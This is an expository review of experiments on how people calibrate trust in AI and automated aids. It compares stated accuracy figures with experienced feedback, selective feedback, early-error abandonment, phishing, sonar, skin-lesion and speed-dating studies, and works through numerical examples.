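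The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have conversations with the AI or see only a one-line hint from it. The table shows how often people in these experiments, and in a fourth described below, took the AI's answer in the last conversation.

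| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One she was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One she was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One she had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One she had right and was sure about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | One she was sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

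People relied less on an adviser that had been wrong when they got feedback, but its record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is in the opposite direction from what would be expected, but it isn't statistically significant.

Even feedback didn't fully solve the problem, as it lowered people's trust in the adviser much more than their reliance on it. In the first experiment, people who had just seen the adviser fail four times out of four rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but 61% still took its answer. Given how unsure they were, about 40% would have switched by chance.

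Feedback also made people more likely to be misled by an adviser's first error. In the third experiment, the last answer the adviser argued for was always wrong. Among people whose adviser had been right until then, 67% of those with feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those without. The feedback had given them good reason to trust the adviser. Most new users of an AI that rarely makes errors are in a similar position, because they have yet to encounter its first one.

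Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. But the difference between 67% and 38% suggests that confirmed successes can also raise reliance, at least when people start with a firm view of their own.

People without feedback noticed some of the errors. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, participants who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. They also rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often. But on the last question, both groups followed the adviser about equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, a user can suspect an error without judging the AI to be less reliable.

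Without feedback, a user can still compare the AI's answers with her own. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), people without feedback reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them, while the advisers' accuracy had no effect on those reports. How much agreement reveals depends on how much the user knows. On two-option questions, if she is right with probability u, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

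ua + (1 − u)(1 − a)

A user who is right 90% of the time agrees with a 98% accurate AI on 88% of questions and with an 80% accurate one on 74%, so she can tell them apart. If she is right only half the time, she agrees with each AI on 50% of questions. Jones and colleagues' participants got about 49% of the original questions right, so they could have learned almost nothing from how often the AI agreed with them, even if the researchers hadn't fixed that rate at 50%.

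People were also better at catching the AI's errors when they were more confident in their own answers, which is when they need an AI least. Across all four experiments, when participants were 90% sure of their answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. The difference was only about 1 point when they were 50% sure.

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Of the 386 adults recruited online, 263 made decisions and the rest acted as advisers, arguing for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Every decision-maker received feedback. Over all five conversations, decision-makers ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was an AI and 65% of the time when it was human. AI advisers were already well ahead in the first conversation, before either kind had a track record.

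A good record also helped the AI far more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, people took the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Perhaps people expect more consistency from software than from a person. The human advisers may also have gained less from being right because they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the correct answer, compared with about 5% for the AI.

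All these error rates are high. If an AI erred in 2% of cases, only about 8% of people would encounter an error in four conversations. The adviser's errors were also deliberate and well argued, nobody earned money for being right, and each person had only five conversations in one session. The experiments can't show how quickly people learn about rare errors. But people who can't tell an adviser that is always wrong from one that is always right are unlikely to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one.

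### When the user's choice decides the feedback

Jones and colleagues decided who received feedback, but in ordinary use this often depends on the user's own choices. When feedback is selective, users learn the outcomes of only some choices, which biases their record of the AI.

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) analyzed this problem mathematically. In their main example, a doctor decides for each patient whether to perform a biopsy. She has her own judgment and a machine's recommendation, and she doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She learns whether a patient had the disease only if she performs the biopsy, and she then uses the result to update her belief about the machine by Bayes' rule.

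She follows the machine if she is fairly sure that it is better than she is, and her own judgment if she is fairly sure that it is worse. If she is unsure which is better, then depending on the numbers, she performs a biopsy only if her judgment and the machine's output both favour it, or if either does.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a better machine recommends biopsies for 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, while a worse machine does so for 70% and 30%. On her own, the doctor would recommend them for 80% and 20%, and her mistakes are independent of the machine's. One patient in ten has the disease, and a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of disease is at least 10%. She then follows the machine if she thinks it is more likely to be the better one, and otherwise follows her own judgment.

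The machine is in fact the better one. Over 1,000 patients, her belief changes as follows:

1. While she follows the machine, she performs biopsies on 90 patients with the disease and 90 without it. She sees the machine proved right 90 times and wrong 90 times, an observed accuracy of 50%. Its true accuracy is 90%, but the 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared never enter her record.
2. Each confirmed disease multiplies her odds that the machine is better by 90/70, or about 1.3. Each false alarm divides them by 3, because a worse machine raises three times as many. Her belief in the machine falls until she starts to follow her own judgment.
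3. She now performs biopsies on 80 patients with the disease and 180 without it. For about 234 of these 260 patients, the machine's recommendation turns out to be right. Her belief rises until she follows the machine again, and the cycle restarts.

She never settles on whether to follow the machine, and she learns how good it is mainly when she isn't following it. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she never stops hesitating over a better machine whenever cases that need action are rare enough, which in this example means about a third of patients or fewer.

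If cases that need action are common, she can make the opposite mistake. Suppose that the machine is less accurate than she is, that 80% of patients have the disease, and that a biopsy is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 80%. If she follows the machine for 1,000 patients, she performs biopsies on 560 with the disease and 60 without it, so its observed accuracy is 90%. Its true accuracy is only 70%, because it also misses 240 patients with the disease, and she never learns of these errors because those patients don't have biopsies. Her confidence in the machine tends to grow, and she may become certain that it is better than she is. This depends partly on luck, because if early results lead her to follow her own judgment for long enough, she will find out that the machine is worse.

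Both failures depend on her learning nothing from patients who don't have a biopsy, but she could learn something by counting how many biopsies the machine recommends. In the example with a rare disease, a better machine recommends 180 biopsies per 1,000 patients and a worse one recommends 340. A doctor who knew how common the disease was could tell the two apart without any biopsy results. De Véricourt and Gurkan's proof is about an idealized learner, and it leaves open whether real doctors would notice the difference.

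A lawyer who reads only the contract clauses that an AI tool flags as risky can misjudge how reliable the tool is. If risky clauses are rare, she will see many false alarms but not the harmless clauses it correctly passed over, so the tool may seem worse than it is. If risky clauses are common, most of its flags will be right and she won't see the risky clauses it missed, so it may seem better than it is.

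### Stopping after an early error

A user who gives up on an AI learns nothing more about it. When bad luck makes an option look worse than it is, people avoid it and never find out, but when good luck makes it look better, they keep choosing it and later results correct the impression. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

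*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias appears even if people only cut back on observations rather than stop. In its example, payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two payoffs. If their average is positive, she observes ten more, and if it is negative, only one more. She then averages all the payoffs she has seen. Across many learners, the mean of these averages is −0.141, and 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

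Learners tend to underestimate the option because fewer payoffs follow a bad start, so it gets diluted less than a good one. A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 ends, on average, at 1/6, because ten further payoffs dilute the first two. A learner who starts at −1 ends, on average, at −2/3. Even perfect Bayesian learners don't fully escape the problem. Their estimates are right on average, but in Denrell's model with normally distributed payoffs, most of them still underestimate the option.

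Now suppose that users of an AI with a 2% error rate notice every error, and quit for good if they see one in their first 20 uses. About 332 out of 1,000 quit. Someone who quits after an error on her fifth use has an observed error rate of 20%, which is also roughly the average among those who quit. The other 668 carry on, and their observed rates approach 2%. Averaged over all users, the observed rate is about 8%, compared with 2% when everyone has the same number of uses.

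Early errors can make users quit only if users notice them. If they notice half, about 182 out of 1,000 quit instead of 332. So when errors are hard to notice, fewer users abandon an AI too early, but those who stay rely on it too much.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites two studies in which early mistakes led people to rely too little on an algorithm later. This fits the hot stove effect, but an early error could also have a lasting influence on people who keep seeing every outcome.

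A user who quits after an early error gets no more evidence about the AI, but one who responds by checking more finds out each time whether it was right, which can correct her distrust. She loses that evidence when she trusts the AI and stops checking. Denrell proves in general that if people sample less when their first impression is good, their final averages are too favourable.

Suppose an AI makes errors in 2% of its outputs, and each of 1,000 users checks her first 20 outputs and stops checking if she finds no error. About 668 stop. If they then notice only one error in five, each will notice about 4 in her next 1,000 uses, or roughly 0.4%. At that rate, a one-minute check seems worthwhile only if an error wastes more than 250 minutes, so the longer record appears to confirm her decision to stop. The other 332 find an error, keep checking, and end up with an observed rate near 2%.

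### Too much reliance and too little

Whether missing feedback makes a user rely too much or too little depends on which outcomes fail to reach her.

| What the user does | What her record lacks | Likely reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on answers she can't judge and that nobody corrects | Most of the AI's errors | Too much |
| Stops checking after a clean trial period | Errors in the unchecked outputs | Too much |
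| Acts only on the AI's alarms, where real problems are common | Problems that the AI missed | Sometimes too much |
| Acts only on the AI's alarms, where real problems are rare | Cases that the AI correctly cleared | Too little, on and off |
| Quits after an early error | Correct outputs that would have followed | Too little |
| Counts every disagreement as an AI error | Cases in which she was the one mistaken | Too little |

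The same person can make several of these mistakes at once. A lawyer who catches an AI inventing a court case may never ask it for a citation again, even after newer versions are much more accurate. She may also keep using its summaries of long contracts without checking them, because an omission is much harder to notice than an invented case.

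## Experiments that vary stated reliability and feedback separately

In everyday use, it is hard to tell what shaped a person's view of an AI. They may have read an accuracy figure, noticed some errors, missed others and forgotten a few. In a laboratory, researchers can fix how often an automated aid errs, then decide who reads a reliability figure and who gets feedback showing the right answers. The simplest design has four groups, which get the figure, the feedback, both or neither. Comparing the groups shows what each source of information changes.

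### Judging emails with a fallible detector

*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test. In two experiments, people used an automated detector to help them tell genuine emails from phishing emails, which pose as messages from a trustworthy sender to steal passwords and other sensitive information. Chen and colleagues varied the detector's reliability, whether people read a description of that reliability, and whether they got feedback, in both easy and difficult tasks.

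Chen, Xiong and colleagues gave the reason for this comparison in a 2016 talk with almost the same title. Most earlier research on automation had varied reliability only by having people use better or worse systems, even though a real user may well have access to the system's exact reliability.

These experiments measured trust subjectively, by asking people to rate how trustworthy the detector was, and objectively, by recording whether they complied with its warnings (Chen, Proctor and Li, 2016, *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*). The objective measure is therefore a measure of reliance.

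Feedback improved the calibration of both people's reported trust and their behavior. Reading a description of the detector's reliability raised reported trust but had no matching effect on behavior. A company that surveyed its users after publishing an accuracy figure might therefore conclude that the figure had worked, even if nobody was using the tool differently.

Raising trust is also different from calibrating it. Suppose two groups use different detectors, one right 60% of the time and the other 90%, and both groups initially estimate their detector's accuracy at 70%. If feedback moves the estimates to 64% and 84%, respectively, both groups become better calibrated. If a description moves both estimates to 78%, calibration improves for the group with the better detector but worsens for the other group.

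*A Human Information-Processing Analysis of Online Deception Detection* (Proctor and Li, 2016) summarizes an early experiment in this line of research. The description affected how much people said they trusted the detector, while feedback affected how reliable they thought it was. People underestimated its reliability even when they had read what it actually was.

One possible reason is that people count every disagreement with the detector as the detector's error. Suppose a user is right about 70% of emails, the detector is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 66% of emails, so a user who counts this way will estimate the detector's reliability at 66% and find the stated 90% exaggerated. Feedback would show her that she was wrong in 27 of every 34 disagreements.

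### What else feedback teaches

Feedback about emails can improve people's judgment of the emails as well as of the detector. This makes the result for reliance harder to interpret, because someone who gets better at judging emails will seem to rely on the detector more sensibly even if she ignores it.

Suppose she makes up her own mind about every email, without looking at the detector's advice, and feedback raises her accuracy from 60% to 80%. With independent mistakes, her agreement with the two detectors changes as follows:

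| Her own accuracy | Agreement with a 90% reliable detector | Agreement with a 60% reliable detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 52% | 6 points |
| 80% | 74% | 56% | 18 points |

The difference triples even though she has learned nothing about either detector. A researcher who measured reliance by agreement would wrongly conclude that feedback had taught her which one to follow.

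This can't be the whole explanation, because feedback also improved the calibration of people's trust ratings. In Jones and colleagues' study, people talked with AI advisers about questions on several unrelated subjects, so learning the answers to four questions would have been little help with the fifth. Feedback still made people less willing to follow an adviser that had always been wrong. Feedback therefore probably does teach people about the aid, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement in the phishing experiments came from this.

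An experiment could separate the two effects by telling some participants how many of the detector's last 20 recommendations were right, but not which ones. They would learn about the detector's reliability but very little about how to recognize phishing.

### False alarms and misses

A phishing detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a genuine email, or miss a phishing email by passing it as genuine. Chen, Mishler and Hu (2021), in *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust*, examined error types together with ways of telling users about reliability.

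In one online experiment, 510 participants each classified 20 emails. The detector classified 60% or 90% of them correctly, and its errors were either all false alarms or all misses. Some participants read the exact percentage, and some got immediate feedback.

People classified more emails correctly when the detector was more reliable and when they got feedback. Neither the stated percentage nor the type of error affected their accuracy on its own. But people agreed less often with a detector that made false alarms than with one that missed phishing emails. When an unreliable detector's errors were all misses, people agreed with it too often, though less so when they got feedback. Their trust ratings followed a similar pattern.

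Users may agree with the detector more often when it misses a phishing email than when it raises a false alarm, because misses are harder to notice. Phishers try to make their emails look genuine, so one that gets past the detector may well fool the user too. When the detector flags an ordinary message from a colleague, the user has good reason to disagree. If this explanation is right, users will notice most of a detector's false alarms but few of its misses, unless somebody tells them the right answers.

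A single reliability figure doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Suppose that 10 of the 20 emails are phishing and that the detector is right about 12 of the 20:

| Detector's verdict | All errors are false alarms | All errors are misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as phishing | 18 emails, 8 of them genuine | 2 emails, both phishing |
| Passed as genuine | 2 emails, both genuine | 18 emails, 8 of them phishing |

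Both detectors are "60% reliable", so someone who has read only that figure can't know which emails to check. A user of the first detector should check every email it flags and can safely open the ones it passes. A user of the second can delete whatever it flags but should check everything it passes.

The experimenters advised designers to provide both feedback and a reliability figure, as long as the aid is reliable. For an unreliable aid, they preferred false alarms to misses if designers have to choose. The preference seems sensible for phishing, where opening one bad email can do far more harm than double-checking a good one. It is less obviously right when alarms are so frequent that users start to ignore them, which human-factors researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

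### Telling people the false-alarm rate

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested a more specific description, the rate of one kind of error, in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Seventy people at Dalhousie University searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. In two blocks of 100 images, an automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It classified 83 images correctly in each block, but it made more false alarms in one block and more misses in the other.

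| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms, out of 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 87% | 79% |
| Share of unmarked images with no mine | 80% | 88% |

Before each block, one of the two groups was told whether the setting was high or low and what false-alarm rate to expect. The other group was told neither. Nobody got feedback during these blocks, so the difference between the groups comes from description alone.

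People who hadn't heard the rate reported mines more readily under the high setting than under the low one. In both blocks, half of the images contained a mine, so these people seem to have been copying the aid, which raised alarms more readily under the high setting. People who had heard the rate responded similarly under both settings. Unlike the stated percentage in the phishing experiments, the stated rate affected people's responses.

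It didn't make them better at finding mines, however. Across both groups, people were right about 81% of images under the low setting and 82% under the high one, compared with 84% in their second block without the aid. The informed group also reported more trust in the aid, even though it wasn't helping. The difference in trust was about half a standard deviation if the groups were equal in size, but with 70 people the true difference could be close to zero.

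The wording of the disclosure makes this result more surprising. Participants were told to expect false alarms on 24% or 12% of "the trials", but those were the rates for images without a mine. Across all images, the rates were 12% and 6%. Anyone who took the disclosure literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as the aid produced.

People trusted the aid more after being told an error rate that exaggerated one of its faults. If they had simply overweighted that rate, as prospect theory predicts for small probabilities, the disclosure should have made them warier. Knocton and colleagues suggest that the disclosure may have helped people understand how the aid worked. An error may also reduce trust less when people expect it.

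### Fifteen skin lesions and no answers

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compares what people learn before using an AI with what they see while using it. In the study, 418 people in the UK evaluated an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a photograph, a score for how likely it was to be melanoma, a score for how dependable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy.

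Ventura and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions. The shortest had no example predictions. Three others each had two examples, either both confident, both unconfident or one of each. The fifth had the mixed pair and warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same. Participants also got one of five sets of cases, which differed in how often the AI was right.

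People who read the warning rated their trust in the predictions about 6 points higher out of 100 than people who read the shortest introduction. But the shortest introduction also lacked examples, and among people who saw the same mixed pair of examples, the warning made no significant difference to trust. The study therefore doesn't show that the warning itself raised trust. It also found no detectable difference between the effects of confident and unconfident examples.

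The comparison between introductions and case sets is harder to interpret. Ventura and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in people's ratings each could explain, and did the same for calibration, the distance between a rating and a benchmark of the AI's performance. They averaged the calibration results over six benchmarks.

| Measure | Variance explained by case set | Further variance explained by introduction |
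|---|---|---|
| General trust questionnaire | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Trust in individual predictions | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Calibration of general trust | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Calibration of trust in individual predictions | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Calibration of estimated accuracy | 33.1% | 3.1% |

Case sets explained nearly ten times as much variance as introductions in the calibration of trust in individual predictions, but almost the same amount in the trust ratings themselves. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants seem to have picked up on differences in prediction quality, and that hands-on experience mattered most.

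### A benchmark that changes with the cases

Much of the tenfold difference may come from the measure itself. Most of the benchmarks, such as the AI's accuracy on the cases a person saw, differ between case sets, so the distance between a rating and its benchmark can change even when the rating doesn't.

Suppose the AI is right about 9 of the 15 cases in one set and 12 of the 15 in another, so the benchmarks are 60% and 80%. Participants don't notice the difference, and both groups rate their trust at 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 12, about the spread that remained in Ventura and colleagues' data. The case set then explains none of the variance in trust. But ratings are on average 10 points too high in the first group and 10 points too low in the second, so the variance in calibration is 10², or 100, between groups and 12², or 144, within them. The case set therefore explains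 100/244, or 41%, of the variance in calibration.

If participants tracked the AI's accuracy perfectly on average, giving mean ratings of 60 and 80, the case set would explain 41% of the variance in trust but none of the variance in calibration, because the average error would be zero in both groups. We would expect the case set to explain a large share of the variance in calibration if people had failed to notice how good their set of predictions was.

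This example uses signed distances, which count ratings that are too high as positive and ratings that are too low as negative. Ignoring the sign would change the numbers, but the problem would remain unless every benchmark were equally far from the average rating.

The general trust questionnaire suggests that something like this happened. Case sets explained 0.2% of the variance in people's scores, so the scores hardly depended on which predictions people had seen. After Ventura and colleagues converted the same scores into distances from the benchmarks, case sets explained 12.4%. Most of that increase probably comes from the benchmarks.

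The raw ratings avoid this problem and show two modest influences of similar size. Even the 5.4% for introductions overstates their overall influence, because only about half of it reflects average differences between the five introductions. The rest reflects differences that varied from one case set to another.

The 6.4% for case sets needn't mean that people learned how accurate the AI was, either. Participants saw the AI's outputs but got no outcome feedback, so they never found out which lesions were melanomas. They could compare a prediction with the photograph, using a short lesson on the warning signs of skin cancer, or go by the scores on the screen. They could have trusted a set more because its predictions looked more confident, whether or not those predictions were right.

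This also makes it unsurprising that Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved with practice over the 15 cases, although they had expected it to.

Average trust in individual predictions was close to the AI's average accuracy on the cases people saw, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any introduction. But a group's ratings can average 70 without anyone having noticed how often the AI was right, and Ventura and colleagues suspect that the match was a coincidence. Participants also had difficulty telling the three ratings apart. Trust and trustworthiness correlated at .93, so Ventura and colleagues combined them. Since participants only rated predictions and never acted on them, the study provides no evidence about reliance.

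### Why these experiments don't test rare errors

The phishing experiments are good evidence that a reliability figure and feedback have different effects, since feedback affected both trust and behaviour while the figure affected only trust. The mine experiment suggests that a more specific description can change behaviour too. But neither result shows that people give rare AI errors too much weight after reading about them or too little after experiencing them.

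One reason is that these experiments don't compare people who read the odds with people who experience them, as the lottery experiments do. In the phishing experiments, the main results compare people who read a figure with people who didn't, and people who got feedback with people who didn't. Chen and colleagues use "gap" to mean that the figure and the feedback affect different measures. To look for the lottery gap, they would have to compare the figure-only group directly with the feedback-only group.

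The errors were also too common to count as rare events. Chen and colleagues describe their 2018 results as extending the description-experience gap from rare events to common ones. In the other experiments, the aid was wrong at least 10% of the time. Each set of 15 skin lesions included at least one false positive and one false negative, so the AI was wrong about at least 2 lesions per set.

Other recent work has used similar reliability rates. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), people decided whether to close a school because of snow, with help from a forecasting aid that was 70% or 90% reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyzes a 60-participant experiment on whether people notice when an aid becomes less reliable. The aid started at 75% or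 90% reliability and then lost up to 10 percentage points.

Short tasks make rare errors difficult to study. With 20 emails, the lowest error rate above zero is 5%, or one error. The table shows how many errors each person would see on average if the aid erred in 2% of cases.

| Task | Cases with the aid | Errors in the experiment | Expected errors at a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, error-type experiment | 20 | 2 or 8 | 0.4 |
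| Sonar images | 200 | 34 | 4 |
| Skin lesions | 15 | At least 2 | 0.3 |

Several of the lottery experiments used a 10% chance as their rare outcome, so a 10% error rate is similar to what they tested, but the expected distortions are smaller than at 2%. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, a stated 10% has a decision weight of about 17%, or 1.7 times the true rate, while a stated 2% has a weight about three times the true rate. If errors happen at random, only 12% of people would see no error in 20 cases at a 10% rate, compared with 67% at a 2% rate. Results from a 90% reliable aid could therefore understate how differently the two groups would behave with a 98% reliable one.

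The experiments also don't charge participants for checking. Participants in the phishing task have to judge every email anyway, so a second look takes only a little extra time and effort. Without a set charge for each check and a set penalty for each uncaught error, researchers can tell whether people rely on an aid more or less than before, but not how much reliance would be best.

A direct test would need errors to be rare and checking to use up points. One group might get feedback on 150 recommendations from an aid, exactly 3 of them wrong. Another group would only read that the aid was right 98% of the time. Both groups would then decide whether to give up 1 point to check each new recommendation. An uncaught error would lose some participants 30 points and others 100. Because the first group would have seen the true error rate, sampling error couldn't explain a difference between the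 groups.

When an error loses 100 points, people should check the recommendations. If sampling error is the whole cause of the gap, both groups will check. If people instead decide from five remembered cases, those with feedback will check only about one recommendation in ten. A third group could see just 20 recommendations, with errors occurring at random, to show how much sampling error adds for a new user. The main obstacle is time, because 150 cases at 30 seconds each would take 75 minutes before anyone made a choice that counted.

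## What happens when a stated figure meets a user's own record

A user's own record with an AI rarely matches its stated accuracy exactly. Someone who has read that the AI is "98% accurate" may have seen no errors in 30 uses, or two errors. How much she relies on the AI depends on the weight she gives to the stated figure and to her own record.

### Two accuracy figures for one model

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments that studied stated accuracy and users' own experience together. People recruited online read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether each person would want to see their date again. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their answer. Each participant made 40 predictions in two blocks of 20. Between the blocks, a screen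 showed how accurate the participant and the model had been in the first block.

The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier cases, and others read no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right in each block.

In the first block, people who had read 90% or 95% followed the model more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated figure mattered much less in the second block, after everyone had seen the 80% on the screen. It explained 1.4% of the variance in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from 6.1% in the first block. Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

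In the phishing experiments, a stated figure raised trust ratings without changing behaviour. In Yin and colleagues' study it changed both, perhaps because they repeated the figure beside every prediction.

The other two experiments varied the model's record. The table shows whether the stated figure still affected how often people followed the model after they saw the screen.

| Participants | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Effect of stated accuracy after the screen |
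|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but smaller than before |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | None detected |
| 757 (same experiment) | 60% or 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at every level |

A stated figure therefore seems to lose most of its influence after a poor record but keep some after a perfect one. The last row shows that some influence can remain even after a poor record. Yin and colleagues suspect that this influence became detectable because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

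The comparison between the poor and the perfect record is also indirect, because participants in the two halves of the 757-person experiment judged different cases. Rechkemmer and Yin compared a poor record with a good one directly in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022). Their 1,224 participants read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate and then learned that it had been right on 11 or 19 of the first 20 cases. All participants saw the same predictions in the second block.

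Reading 90% instead of 60% increased switching by 0.19 standard deviations on average, but the increase was 0.41 standard deviations larger after the good record (19 correct predictions) than after the poor one (11). This implies an increase of roughly 0.4 standard deviations after the good record and close to zero after the poor one. Trust ratings showed a similar difference.

### A record that people read off a screen

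In both studies, participants saw "observed accuracy" as a percentage and never found out whether any particular prediction was right. That percentage is itself a description, though of cases they had just worked through. The experiments therefore compare a figure about many earlier cases with a figure about 20 recent ones.

This matters because most of the reasons experience misleads people don't apply when they see a summary screen. Participants couldn't overlook an error, forget one, or judge the model from a few remembered cases. Rechkemmer and Yin also repeated the summary figure beside every prediction in the second block. A real user's record is much less exact, and the experiments can't show whether she would give it less weight for that reason or more weight because it came from her own experience.

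Statistically, 20 new cases should barely lower anyone's estimate of a model's accuracy. Yin and colleagues had tested their models on 500 people, although participants read only that the data set was large. If a model was right on 450 of those 500 and then on 11 of 20 new cases, its overall record is 461 out of 520, or 89%, down from 90%.

A user's own results deserve more weight if her cases might differ from the test cases, and with AI they often do. A developer may measure accuracy on tidy exam questions, while a user asks about her own badly labelled spreadsheet. Her 20 cases are then the only evidence of how accurate the AI is on her work.

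The screen also showed people their own accuracy. In the first experiment, people followed the model more in the second block than in the first, whatever figure they had read, even if they had read 95% and then saw 80%. Yin and colleagues' best explanation is that people compared the model's accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had been at least as accurate as the model.

The one exception was among people who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it get 55% right. Even those who had done worse than the model didn't clearly follow it more afterwards.

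### Counting a stated figure as 20 past cases

A simple rule for combining the two sources is to treat the stated figure as if it were a record of 20 past cases, and then add the cases the user has seen. If the stated accuracy is s and she has seen k correct outputs out of n, her estimate of the AI's accuracy is

(20s + k) / (20 + n)

The number 20 is arbitrary, but it gives the stated figure and the first block equal weight, which makes the rule easy to test against these experiments.

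| Stated accuracy | Estimate after 11 right out of 20 | Estimate after 20 right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.5% | 80% |
| 90% | 72.5% | 95% |
| 95% | 75% | 97.5% |

The rule fits the first experiment well. It predicts that seeing 20 cases will halve the difference between people who read different figures. The variance that a factor explains grows with the square of the difference it makes. For switching, the variance explained fell from 6.1% to 1.4%, so the difference shrank to about 48% of its earlier size, if people varied as much in other ways as before. The same calculation gives 44% for overall agreement with the model and 40% for trust ratings. These results are consistent with people giving the stated figure as much weight as about 14 to 18 past cases.

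But the rule can't explain why the record's quality matters. It predicts that people who read 60% and people who read 90% will differ by 15 points whether 11 or all 20 predictions were correct. For 60% and 95%, the predicted difference is 17.5 points in both cases. Counting the stated figure as a different fixed number of cases wouldn't help, because the predicted difference would still be the same after a poor record as after a perfect one.

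One possible explanation is that the stated figure shifts users' estimates of the AI's accuracy equally after both records, but changes their choices only after the perfect one. When a user disagrees with the AI on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, she should switch to the AI's answer if its accuracy is higher than her confidence in her own. Suppose she is 85% sure. After 11 correct predictions, she keeps her answer whether she read 60% or 90%, because either figure leaves her estimate of the AI's accuracy below 85%. After 20 correct predictions, she keeps it if she read 60% but switches if she read 90%.

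If she is 65% sure, the result is the opposite. The stated figure determines whether she switches after the poor record, but after the perfect record she switches whatever the figure is. So this explanation requires people to be very sure of many answers that they later have the chance to change. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants had little reason to be that sure, since they got only 54% of the first block right on their own.

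People may also stop believing a figure that their own record contradicts. A model that is really 90% accurate gets 11 or fewer out of 20 right in about one block in 17,000. But a model that is really 60% accurate gets all 20 right in about one block in 27,000, so someone who applied the same standard to both figures would also reject the 60% figure after a perfect record. Disbelief would therefore explain the observed pattern only if people were more suspicious of claims that turn out too high than of claims that turn out too low, which would be sensible if they think of accuracy figures as advertising.

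Disappointment would have a similar effect. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research suggesting that people adjust their trust based on both the outcomes and how they compare with expectations. For someone who read 90% and saw 55%, the result was 35 points below what she expected, while for someone who read 60% and saw 100%, it was 40 points above. If a shortfall lowers trust more than a pleasant surprise raises it, the higher figure will lose its advantage after a poor record but keep some of it after a perfect one. A shortfall of 10 or 15 points didn't have this effect in the first experiment, so the shortfall may need to be large.

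### Trust is not belief

The 20-case rule predicts what people believe about the AI's accuracy, but Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model and how much they said they trusted it. Rechkemmer and Yin also asked people how likely each prediction was to be right. The table shows their second-block results, in standard deviations, for higher stated accuracy, higher observed accuracy, and higher confidence scores on the predictions.

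| Measure | Stated 90% instead of 60% | Observed 95% instead of 55% | High instead of low confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions are right | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.19 | 0.75 | No clear effect |
| Trust rating | 0.10, not clearly above zero | 0.77 | No clear effect |

The model's record affected switching and trust much more than belief, while confidence scores changed belief without reliably changing anything else. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people anchored their answers about belief on the confidence score because both were numbers between 0 and 1.

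They report that the stated figure affected switching and trust ratings more after a good record, but they mention no such effect for belief. This fits the idea that people's estimates shift by the same amount whatever the record, and that the difference arises when they decide whether to switch. But a threshold for switching can't explain the trust ratings, which people gave on a ten-point scale, so some disappointment or suspicion is probably involved too.

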